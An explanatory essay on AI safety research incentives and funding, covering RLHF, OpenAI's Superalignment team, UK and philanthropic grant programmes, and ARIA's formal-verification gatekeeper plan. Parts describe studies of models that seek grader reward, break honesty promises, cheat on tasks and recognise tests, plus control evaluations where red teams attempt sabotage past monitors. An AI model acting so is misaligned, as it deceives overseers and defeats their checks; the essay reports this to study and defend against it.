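After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model replies to the stain question with more questions 90% of the time, which scores 0, and with advice 10% of the time, which scores 2. With β at 0.5, advice gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.5, and asking more questions gets 0.9, so the trained chatbot gives advice about 86% of the time.

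The exponential magnifies the reward model's mistakes just as much. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, training multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by e², or about 7.4. Delaney and colleagues describe the long-run version of this problem, which researchers call scalable oversight. As systems become more capable, people find it harder to judge their answers, and the comparisons become less reliable evidence of what people want.

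Several of the 31 papers concern possible remedies. One is to have an AI system judge answers against written principles, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. This is cheap and already works. Another is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning and a person picks the winner. Debate was still speculative, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that would produce results sooner.

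Training models on human feedback had such clear commercial value that a company with no interest in preventing accidents would still have paid for the research. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

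### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues asked whether research in each category would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, and make its product more useful. They used the answers to guess at the companies' unpublished work and what they would do next.

Companies have good reasons to study human feedback, which makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or produce illegal text and, most of all, makes it more helpful. Other alignment research is much less attractive to them. A system trained never to acquire resources or pursue a goal persistently might be safer, but it would be worse at work that companies hope to sell it for, such as managing a supply chain. Model organisms bring bad publicity and perhaps legal trouble, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own experiments had revealed the danger. Delaney and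 colleagues therefore expected little corporate work on model organisms, though they noted that Anthropic had pioneered it.

In security, they analysed the incentives for robustness and control. Robustness opens up markets such as surgery and driving, where customers and regulators won't accept a system that fails on unusual inputs. The incentives for control were weaker. They knew of no regulation that called for it, and speculated that companies might not want to advertise safeguards that assume their own models have bad intentions. Even so, they thought companies would adopt control if outside researchers showed it was promising.

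Their analysis did not cover protecting model weights, but the same reasoning applies. A company has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft of its weights because they are its product. But it has no commercial reason to spend as much as the public would want, because if a thief used the model to attack hospitals, most of the damage would be to people who aren't the company's customers. Restricting the company's own agents is even less attractive, because withholding passwords makes them slower or less useful, and the benefit is the absence of an accident.

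AI companies have less incentive to study formal verification than security or value alignment. Proofs attract little public attention, regulators can't easily require what nobody yet knows how to do, and a provably safe system may at first be simpler and less capable than its rivals. Delaney and colleagues listed safety by design among the areas likely to progress slowly without outside funding.

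Weak incentives only partly explain the neglect, because many researchers also doubt that the work is tractable. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defends a trial-and-error approach with several independent safeguards, or "bumpers", as the best option available if capabilities keep advancing quickly. The post concedes that this largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that using the same tests repeatedly will select for models that pass them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had championed mathematical theories of agency, also moved away from them because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Neither view rules out narrower proofs about software.

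Researchers disagree about how far commercial incentives for safety will improve on their own. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that agents will need to be safe to be useful as they take on more important work, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on. Stuart Russell goes further in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

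Delaney and colleagues left out the values of a company's leaders and staff because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between research areas. That omission probably matters most for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a reply to a critic from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei lists steps that he says cost the company a lot, including strict biology filters that drive away some scientists and a delay of about four months in the general release of its strongest models. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to take them. The filters and the delay mainly guard against misuse, so although they are evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, they are much weaker evidence that it will fund accident research with no commercial use.

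### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 work on human feedback. It had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

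Human feedback works poorly if people can't judge the work of a superhuman system, so OpenAI's team proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and running it at enormous scale. That takes a lot of computing power, which is why OpenAI pledged compute instead of money. In early experiments, its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in the much smaller GPT-2. They also had weak models supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The stronger models often did better than their supervisors, but not as well as when they were trained on correct labels.

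OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but none of what it secured later. If the company's total over those four years came to ten times the 2023 amount, the team would have received 2% of it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently didn't get the share of computing power it had been promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never given it close to the promised share. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar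 research.

The incentives analysis would have predicted this fairly well. Research on supervising systems that don't yet exist doesn't improve this year's product, and it competes for the processors that train and run that product. One failed pledge at one company is a small sample, and the departures also followed a bitter fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023. But the failed pledge is a good reason to discount any announced share of effort unless the company says what it is a share of and lets an outsider check.

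Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, with Accenture placing evaluators inside Anthropic. Tom's Guide does not break down the money by type of research. Anthropic acknowledges that the rules for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

### What the alignment effort has achieved so far

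Training from human feedback clearly made models more helpful. It is much harder to establish whether a well-behaved model has learned what people want or only what earns a good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes one of the best attempts to find out.

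The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its work, rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned model behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make a model believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. They couldn't just say this in the request, because a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

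They planted the belief through training instead. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is better. The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers describing a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on those documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions. If *R*₁ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants them and *R*₂ the rate in the other, the measure is

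$$\Delta = \ln \frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln \frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive Δ means that the model does what the grader wants when the users want something else. Planting a belief only about what the grader wanted had given misleading results, because models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks it identified the right authority each time. These models were model organisms, a kind of research that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to avoid.

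Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one long training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were closer, at 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 sets of programming tasks, though its strength varied from task to task.

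The models tested were unreleased intermediate versions, and the tests cover only coding, where graders are especially easy to notice. The result is still a problem for the usual remedy, which is to train against misbehaviour when it appears. A reward-seeking model may learn only what the grader rewards in that situation. If it predicts this correctly, it scores as well as an aligned model, so training does not correct it.

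Released models seem to be getting better on the surface. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security start-up Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated in more than 10%. Gray Swan warned that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Over 50 independent opportunities, the chance of cheating at least once is about 33% for a model with a 0.8% rate and 88% for one with a 4.1% rate.

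Successful alignment would produce a low rate of cheating, but so would a reward-seeking model that had learned that graders now punish it. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that companies can reduce a visible fault once it has consequences for them, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do when no one is grading them.

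Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues, on the basis of eight main claims, that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The report holds that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. None of the eight claims concerns a formal proof. Anthropic names several limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

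METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, which is a criticism of its security engineering.

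The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for a November follow-up on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If these models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable, and alignment and security work will have to provide the assurance that METR could not yet find in it.

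## Grant programmes for alignment and security since 2025

Researchers outside the AI companies rely heavily on grants. Grant-makers publish what they want to fund and often why, so outsiders can study their choices more easily than a company's. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) and the British government's AI Security Institute made detailed choices about what to fund. Both put more effort into alignment than into formal verification or security, but Open Philanthropy favoured experiments on existing language models, while the institute funded a good deal of theory.

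### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, about six times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars on the eight its staff most wanted to fund and daggers on three where they would set a high bar. The table sorts the areas by the failure each is meant to prevent.

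| Kind of work | Areas | Starred | Discouraged | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | 18 | 7 | 3 | Models that fake good behaviour in training; interpretability |
| Security engineering | 2 | 1 | 0 | Tests of safeguards against a model that attempts sabotage |
| Formal verification | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mostly misuse prevention | 1 | 0 | 0 | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model |

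Three of the 18 alignment areas could reasonably go under security: hidden backdoors, new ways to make models resist attack, and models that hide coded meanings in their written reasoning. Moving all three would leave alignment with 15 areas and security with five. The table shows the areas in which Open Philanthropy asked for research, not how much money each received, and a few areas may have received most of it.

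Open Philanthropy (2025) explained its preference for alignment in a guide to the areas. In discussing jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules), its staff wrote that they cared more about violations that nobody is trying to cause than about whether an adversary can cause them. They also wanted to study *competent* violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal over many steps. They expected plain mistakes to become rarer as developers made models more capable, so a charity would gain little by working on those.

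Open Philanthropy gave two broader motivations. The first was that companies might soon deploy AI agents able to do most of the work of human professionals, and that these agents might have goals nobody gave them. Its staff called the reasons for expecting this plausible but not conclusive. The second was that many current methods, including training from human feedback, work only while a system can't completely outsmart its overseers, which is a problem for systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy therefore also wanted a theory that would predict how a model behaves in new situations. It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might be enough time if AI progress was slow or if AI assistants did much of the research.

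That second motivation is in some tension with Open Philanthropy's decision to discourage work on more transparent model designs, on the concepts behind AI risk, and on entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, all of which might contribute to such a theory. It said that the first two had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability, and that work on new approaches had failed to make clear progress. For all three, it added that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones.

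A funder's lack of expertise can matter as much as a problem's low tractability. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which five would succeed, and can afford ten grants. A perfect judge would fund all five, while someone choosing at random would fund an average of 0.5. The field would look ten times less worthwhile to the second funder, who would be right to spend the money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy also said that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so the absence of formal verification is only weak evidence that verification is a poor investment. The guide comes closest to formal verification in an interpretability area on very small neural networks, where Open Philanthropy hoped researchers would test whether understanding a network in more detail allows shorter proofs about what it does.

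### Rare failures and deliberate sabotage

One starred area, estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour, is meant, like verification, to deal with failures that ordinary testing misses. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

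$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A model with that rate that answered a billion requests a day would still fail about ten times a day.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests. Researchers choose inputs from a distribution *Q* in which failures are more common than in the real distribution *D*, then correct for having done so:

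$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\right]$$

If *Q* makes an input 1,000 times more common, a failure on that input counts for a thousandth as much. Researchers still have to find some inputs that cause failures, unless they use *activation extrapolation*. In this method, they record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a simpler statistical distribution to it, and calculate how much of that distribution falls in the region that would produce the failure.

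Wu and Hilton, in a comparison that Open Philanthropy cites, found that importance sampling gave better results than extrapolation. Open Philanthropy was still more excited about extrapolation, because it may work for failures too rare for any search to find. Both methods give only estimates, and only for inputs drawn from the stated distribution, so neither offers the guarantee that a proof would.

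Control evaluations, the one starred area that is clearly security engineering, test whether safeguards would hold if a model were trying to do harm. A blue team builds a system that uses AI models for a valuable task and adds monitoring or human checks. A red team then controls the models' behaviour and tries to cause a specified harm before the blue team catches it. Researchers can run these tests without knowing whether the model really has bad intentions, which alignment researchers find hard to determine.

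The red team has to finish its sabotage before anyone notices, which helps the defenders. If the sabotage takes ten steps and a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one step 89% of the time. By contrast, someone hijacking an agent through a malicious web page may need only one success and can usually try again. Open Philanthropy preferred settings where standard security measures weren't enough and the blue team had to rely on people or other AI systems for oversight. This leaves conventional protection to the security industry, which is the right choice for a funder looking for neglected work.

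### What the new name changed

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

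"Security" in the institute's name means protecting the country, which is much broader than security engineering, and most of the dangers the government listed are deliberate misuse. A shift towards "security" in this sense could therefore leave the balance between alignment and security engineering unchanged.

Kyle's accounts of the change are hard to reconcile. He said that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later he told Parliament that the name better reflected priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025). But he also announced a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he wrote that other programmes in his department already dealt with those subjects (Kyle, 2025). He kept accidents in scope in the same letter, warning that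 risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Critics saw a larger shift. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the renaming a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that such systems have vulnerabilities of their own. These are reasonable worries about the institute's purpose and independence, but its grants over the following year suggest that it did not give up on alignment.

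### Three grant funds

The institute has run three main grant programmes.

| Programme | Money | Grants | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | At least 25 if fully spent | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Over 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |

The Systemic Safety Grants aim to protect the hospitals, courts, banks and other institutions that use AI. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, from which an expert panel and then the institute chose 20. Judging by the titles, only two are clearly security engineering: an Oxford project on the safety of agents that control a computer's operating system, and an Imperial College London project on running AI models confidentially and in separate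 compartments. A third project, led by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, is closer to alignment, since it studies how an AI system should choose when neither option is better than the other. Most of the others cover topics such as disinformation, workers' skills and medical oversight.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and was the first fund created under the AI Security Institute's new name. Ministers promoted it as security research, but alignment was one of its four priorities. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the others as safeguards against misuse, protocols for controlling AI systems, and resilience in systems and infrastructure. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open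 questions in technical AI safety.

The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, is three times the size of the other two programmes together. It started with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, about $36 million at the exchange rate of the time and close to what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them.

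The project covers more than its name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two research goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is mostly security engineering. The other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions, which is alignment. The £27 million is therefore an upper limit on what the programme spent on alignment.

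Some of the work overlaps with verification. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the project, argues on the AI Security Institute's website that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training searches through many possible behaviours for those that score well, so if a rule has a loophole, the search will tend to find it. A method that works in 99.9% of cases may then fail in practice, just as a checksum that catches most random errors fails against an attacker who looks for changes it misses. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and another adviser, favours proofs because AI systems are attractive targets for attackers.

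Lincoln wants proofs about alignment protocols, which are procedures for training or supervising a system, rather than about finished software such as seL4. A guarantee about a protocol could cover any model trained with it, but would depend on assumptions about how learning works, which researchers understand much less well than they understand an operating system. Another agency, ARIA, runs the main British public programme for proofs about particular systems and also contributes to the Alignment Project.

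### What the alignment grants pay for

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received one grant for a system called Scientist AI. Ordinary language models learn to continue text whether it is true or false. According to the AI Security Institute, LawZero's system will record where each piece of web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can treat a claim as something a particular source asserted. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in natural language so that people can follow the reasoning. The checker's training also minimises its agency, on the theory that a component with few goals of its own has less reason to deceive.

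This is a bet that a system can be very capable without pursuing goals. Checking is still difficult, because people have to establish that the checker learned to be accurate and not merely to look accurate. The language the components use with each other could also come to carry hidden meanings, a problem Open Philanthropy starred as "encoded reasoning".

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height stands for the model's error. The ball comes to rest in a valley, but it's hard to predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

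A textbook case from physics shows how that is possible. A ball rolling without friction keeps its total energy *E*. If its path is chaotic enough to explore everywhere it has the energy to reach, the time it spends near a point θ at height *V*(θ) is proportional to

$$\left(E - V(\theta)\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions, which for a neural network is the number of weights. Lower points get more of the time, and a large *n* greatly magnifies the preference. With 1,002 dimensions, a point where *E* − *V* is 1% larger gets about 1.01^500, or 145 times, as much.

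Someone who knows the distribution can calculate how likely training is to end in one kind of solution rather than another, and might be able to change those odds. The institute hopes this would allow developers to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. But developers would first need to know which regions contain the aligned models, and the formula does not identify them. Silverstein and Ganguli have also yet to show that the method works at a meaningful scale.

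Other grants have more immediate uses. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a two-year grant that pays five researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested, a problem that Anthropic's Risk Report also raised. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta in Canada is using statistical tools for rare events to estimate failure rates too small for ordinary testing to detect. Jiang's project would have fitted into Open Philanthropy's starred area. Much of the rest of the programme, in fields such as complexity theory, economics and cryptography, would have been less likely to win funding from Open Philanthropy. It wrote that experiments on today's models were usually more sensible than mathematics or theorising, except on questions that experiments can't settle.

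### Company money and the missing second round

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the £12 million that new partners added in February 2026. Its contribution was larger than the whole 2015 grant round. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that requires the largest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are often at least as well placed to do conceptual and theoretical work. OpenAI particularly wanted research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. This preference fits the incentives that Delaney and colleagues described, and grants are a cheap way to support such work.

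Researchers who depend on AI companies for money may be slow to criticise them. OpenAI says that its grant didn't affect the selection process and only allowed the institute to fund more projects that reviewers had already approved. That protects the first round from company influence reasonably well, but it would protect later rounds less if applicants came to expect company money and chose their topics accordingly.

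No second round has followed so far. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gives no reason. The institute may have wanted to see results before paying for more, or the partners may not have offered enough new money. Academics who had planned to apply lost a source of funding at short notice, which makes it harder to build a career on the subject.

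Lack of money at the institute doesn't seem a sufficient explanation. In plans published in October 2025, its parent department allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned £60 million budget.

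The rest of the October package went mainly to defence against attackers and disease. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes, £100 million for a laboratory to counter biological threats, and another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. The cyber-defence programmes and the laboratory are not alignment research, and most of their work is not AI accident prevention. The institute could still spend part of its £120 million on alignment, so it is too early to conclude that the government has replaced alignment funding with security funding. But after a year of prominent AI security incidents, ministers were quicker to fund defence against attacks than to renew a popular alignment programme.

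### How large the two funders are

An independent dataset lists 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Its compiler took each entry from a primary source and rated their confidence in it. They concluded that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. The dataset itemises about $764 million in grants and attributes $159 million of this to the British institute, $74 million to ARIA, and smaller amounts to programmes in Canada, the United States and Australia.

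The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a grant. The institute's three programmes total about £36 million ($48 million), even including its partners' money. Most of the $159 million must therefore be the cost of running the institute, whose staff test models and do their own research. The dataset also leaves out philanthropists' annual totals to avoid double counting, so it misses any donation that it doesn't list individually. Its compiler collected recent events much more thoroughly than old ones, which exaggerates growth.

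A separate digest of private AI safety funders, from summer 2026, makes philanthropy look much larger. It combines public grant lists, announcements and rough estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
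| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

According to the digest, Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million in 2025. The event dataset records only about $335 million from all funders, public and private, for the two and a half years from the start of 2024. The two figures can't both be nearly complete, and the dataset's is more likely to be too low. On this evidence, governments have become major funders of AI safety but probably did not overtake private donors.

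The digest also has weaknesses. Coefficient's $400 million includes only its public grants, and it covers policy, training and support for organisations as well as technical research. The 2025 call, at $40 million, would have been a tenth of that total. The 2026 figures are less reliable. The estimate for Longview, which advises other donors, doubles the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gives through another.

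Even allowing for these errors, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the private money that the digest counts for 2025, so the limits of its staff's expertise matter far more than they would at a smaller funder. The Alignment Project was one of the few other sources of large grants for researchers whose work Coefficient's evaluators don't feel able to judge. If the 2026 estimates are right, Coefficient's share will fall to a little under 60%, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so much of its $250 million may go to work outside all three kinds of accident research.

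## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and formal verification

The British government has committed more than twice as much money to formal verification as to the Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, long-shot research, runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*; University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, published its plan in February 2024. Researchers started work in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, though ARIA has since dropped a large part of the plan.

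### The original plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, observed that very few people were working on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, even within AI safety, because most of the field thought such guarantees either impossible or too slow and costly to be worth having. Dalrymple's way around the cost was to have the most capable AI models do the laborious parts, without anyone having to trust them. For each application, those models would help human experts to produce:

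- a world model, meaning a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI system will act;
- a safety specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes in terms of that model and limits how likely they may be;
- a proof certificate, meaning evidence that the AI system meets the specification, in a form that a small and simple program can check;
- a gatekeeper, which lets the AI system act only while such a certificate holds, and otherwise switches to a simpler backup controller.

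In the theorem "if φ, then ψ", φ comes from the world model, ψ comes from the specification, and the certificate is the proof. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications limits the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unhurt had it done nothing. Stating this limit requires a world model, because a rule about the system's outputs alone can't refer to an injury.

The certificate removes the need for trust. If a stranger claims that 3,599 is not a prime number and offers 59 × 61 as evidence, one multiplication is enough to confirm the claim, whatever the stranger's motives. Finding the factors takes longer than checking them, and far longer for large numbers. Proofs also take longer to find than to check. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, and a checker that people have verified will reject invalid ones.

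ARIA divided the work into three areas. Tooling teams would build a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates, and ARIA funded 22 theory projects to support this, many in category theory and probability. One non-profit would receive £18 million to adapt frontier models for writing world models, finding proofs and training controllers that engineers could verify. Applications teams would then find users for the results. Nine of these teams joined in April 2025, and one, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing what to model.

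Dalrymple's larger hope was that countries and companies would agree to run their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Doing so means giving up some profit, and they have little reason to do it unless others will too. In a simple game-theory model, Dalrymple supposed that people currently expect the approach to take about 30 years and to earn about 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI, in which case an agreement isn't worth having. If a demonstration convinced them that it would take under 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value, agreeing could become a stable choice for everybody. The programme therefore needed a demonstration, and balancing an electricity grid was one candidate.

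### A power grid behind a gatekeeper

A toy version of the grid problem, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. Suppose an AI controller sets the output of a large group of batteries once a second. Let *x* be the distance of the frequency from 50 hertz, *u* the power in gigawatts that the batteries supply (negative when they are charging), and *w* any imbalance in the rest of the grid that nobody forecast. The world model is

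$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(u_t + w_t), \qquad |u_t| \leq 1, \quad |w_t| \leq 0.5$$

The model limits *w* to half a gigawatt without predicting its value or assigning it a probability, and the proof has to work for every value within that limit. The safety specification is that the frequency always stays within half a hertz of 50 Hz, or |*x*| ≤ 0.5.

The gatekeeper lets the AI controller's proposal through only if

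$$|x_t + 0.2\,u_t| \leq 0.4$$

An unforecast imbalance can move the frequency by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 hertz in a second, so after any approved action the frequency is still within 0.5 hertz of 50. If a proposal fails the check, the backup controller takes over and uses as much battery power as it needs to push the frequency back towards 50. At full power the batteries can shift it by 0.2 hertz in a second. Even from the edge of the safe range, the backup therefore reduces the deviation to 0.3 hertz, and an unforecast imbalance can raise it to at most 0.4. Every second that starts in the safe range also ends there, so the grid never leaves it.

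Suppose the frequency is 49.7 hertz and electricity is cheap, so the AI controller proposes charging the batteries at 0.8 gigawatts. The gatekeeper calculates *x* + 0.2*u* = −0.3 − 0.16 = −0.46 and rejects the proposal. The backup instead discharges the batteries at full power, and a second later the frequency is between 49.8 and 50 hertz.

In this design, the gatekeeper checks each action as it comes, so nobody has to verify the AI controller, which can be a neural network of any size with any goals. Dalrymple's plan also included training networks that engineers could verify in advance, which is a much harder problem.

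The guarantee holds only while *w* stays within its assumed limit. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost about 1.9 gigawatts of generation within two minutes, but the grid operator had reserves for a loss of only 1 gigawatt. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and automatic systems cut off more than a million customers. Verification using a model that ruled out losses above 1 gigawatt would have certified a controller that couldn't cope that afternoon. A monitor can calculate *w* from each new reading and raise the alarm when it exceeds the limit, but only after the assumption has failed.

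Where a world model gives surprises a probability instead of a hard limit, the certificate can be a function *V* that assigns a danger score to every state of the system. It has to satisfy three conditions:

$$V(x) \geq 0, \qquad V(x) \geq 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\right] \leq V(x_t)$$

If it does, the probability that the system *ever* becomes unsafe is at most *V*(*x*₀), its score at the start, for the same reason that gamblers can't beat a fair game. Somebody who starts with a penny and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a pound, whatever strategy they use. Likewise, a system that starts with a score of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

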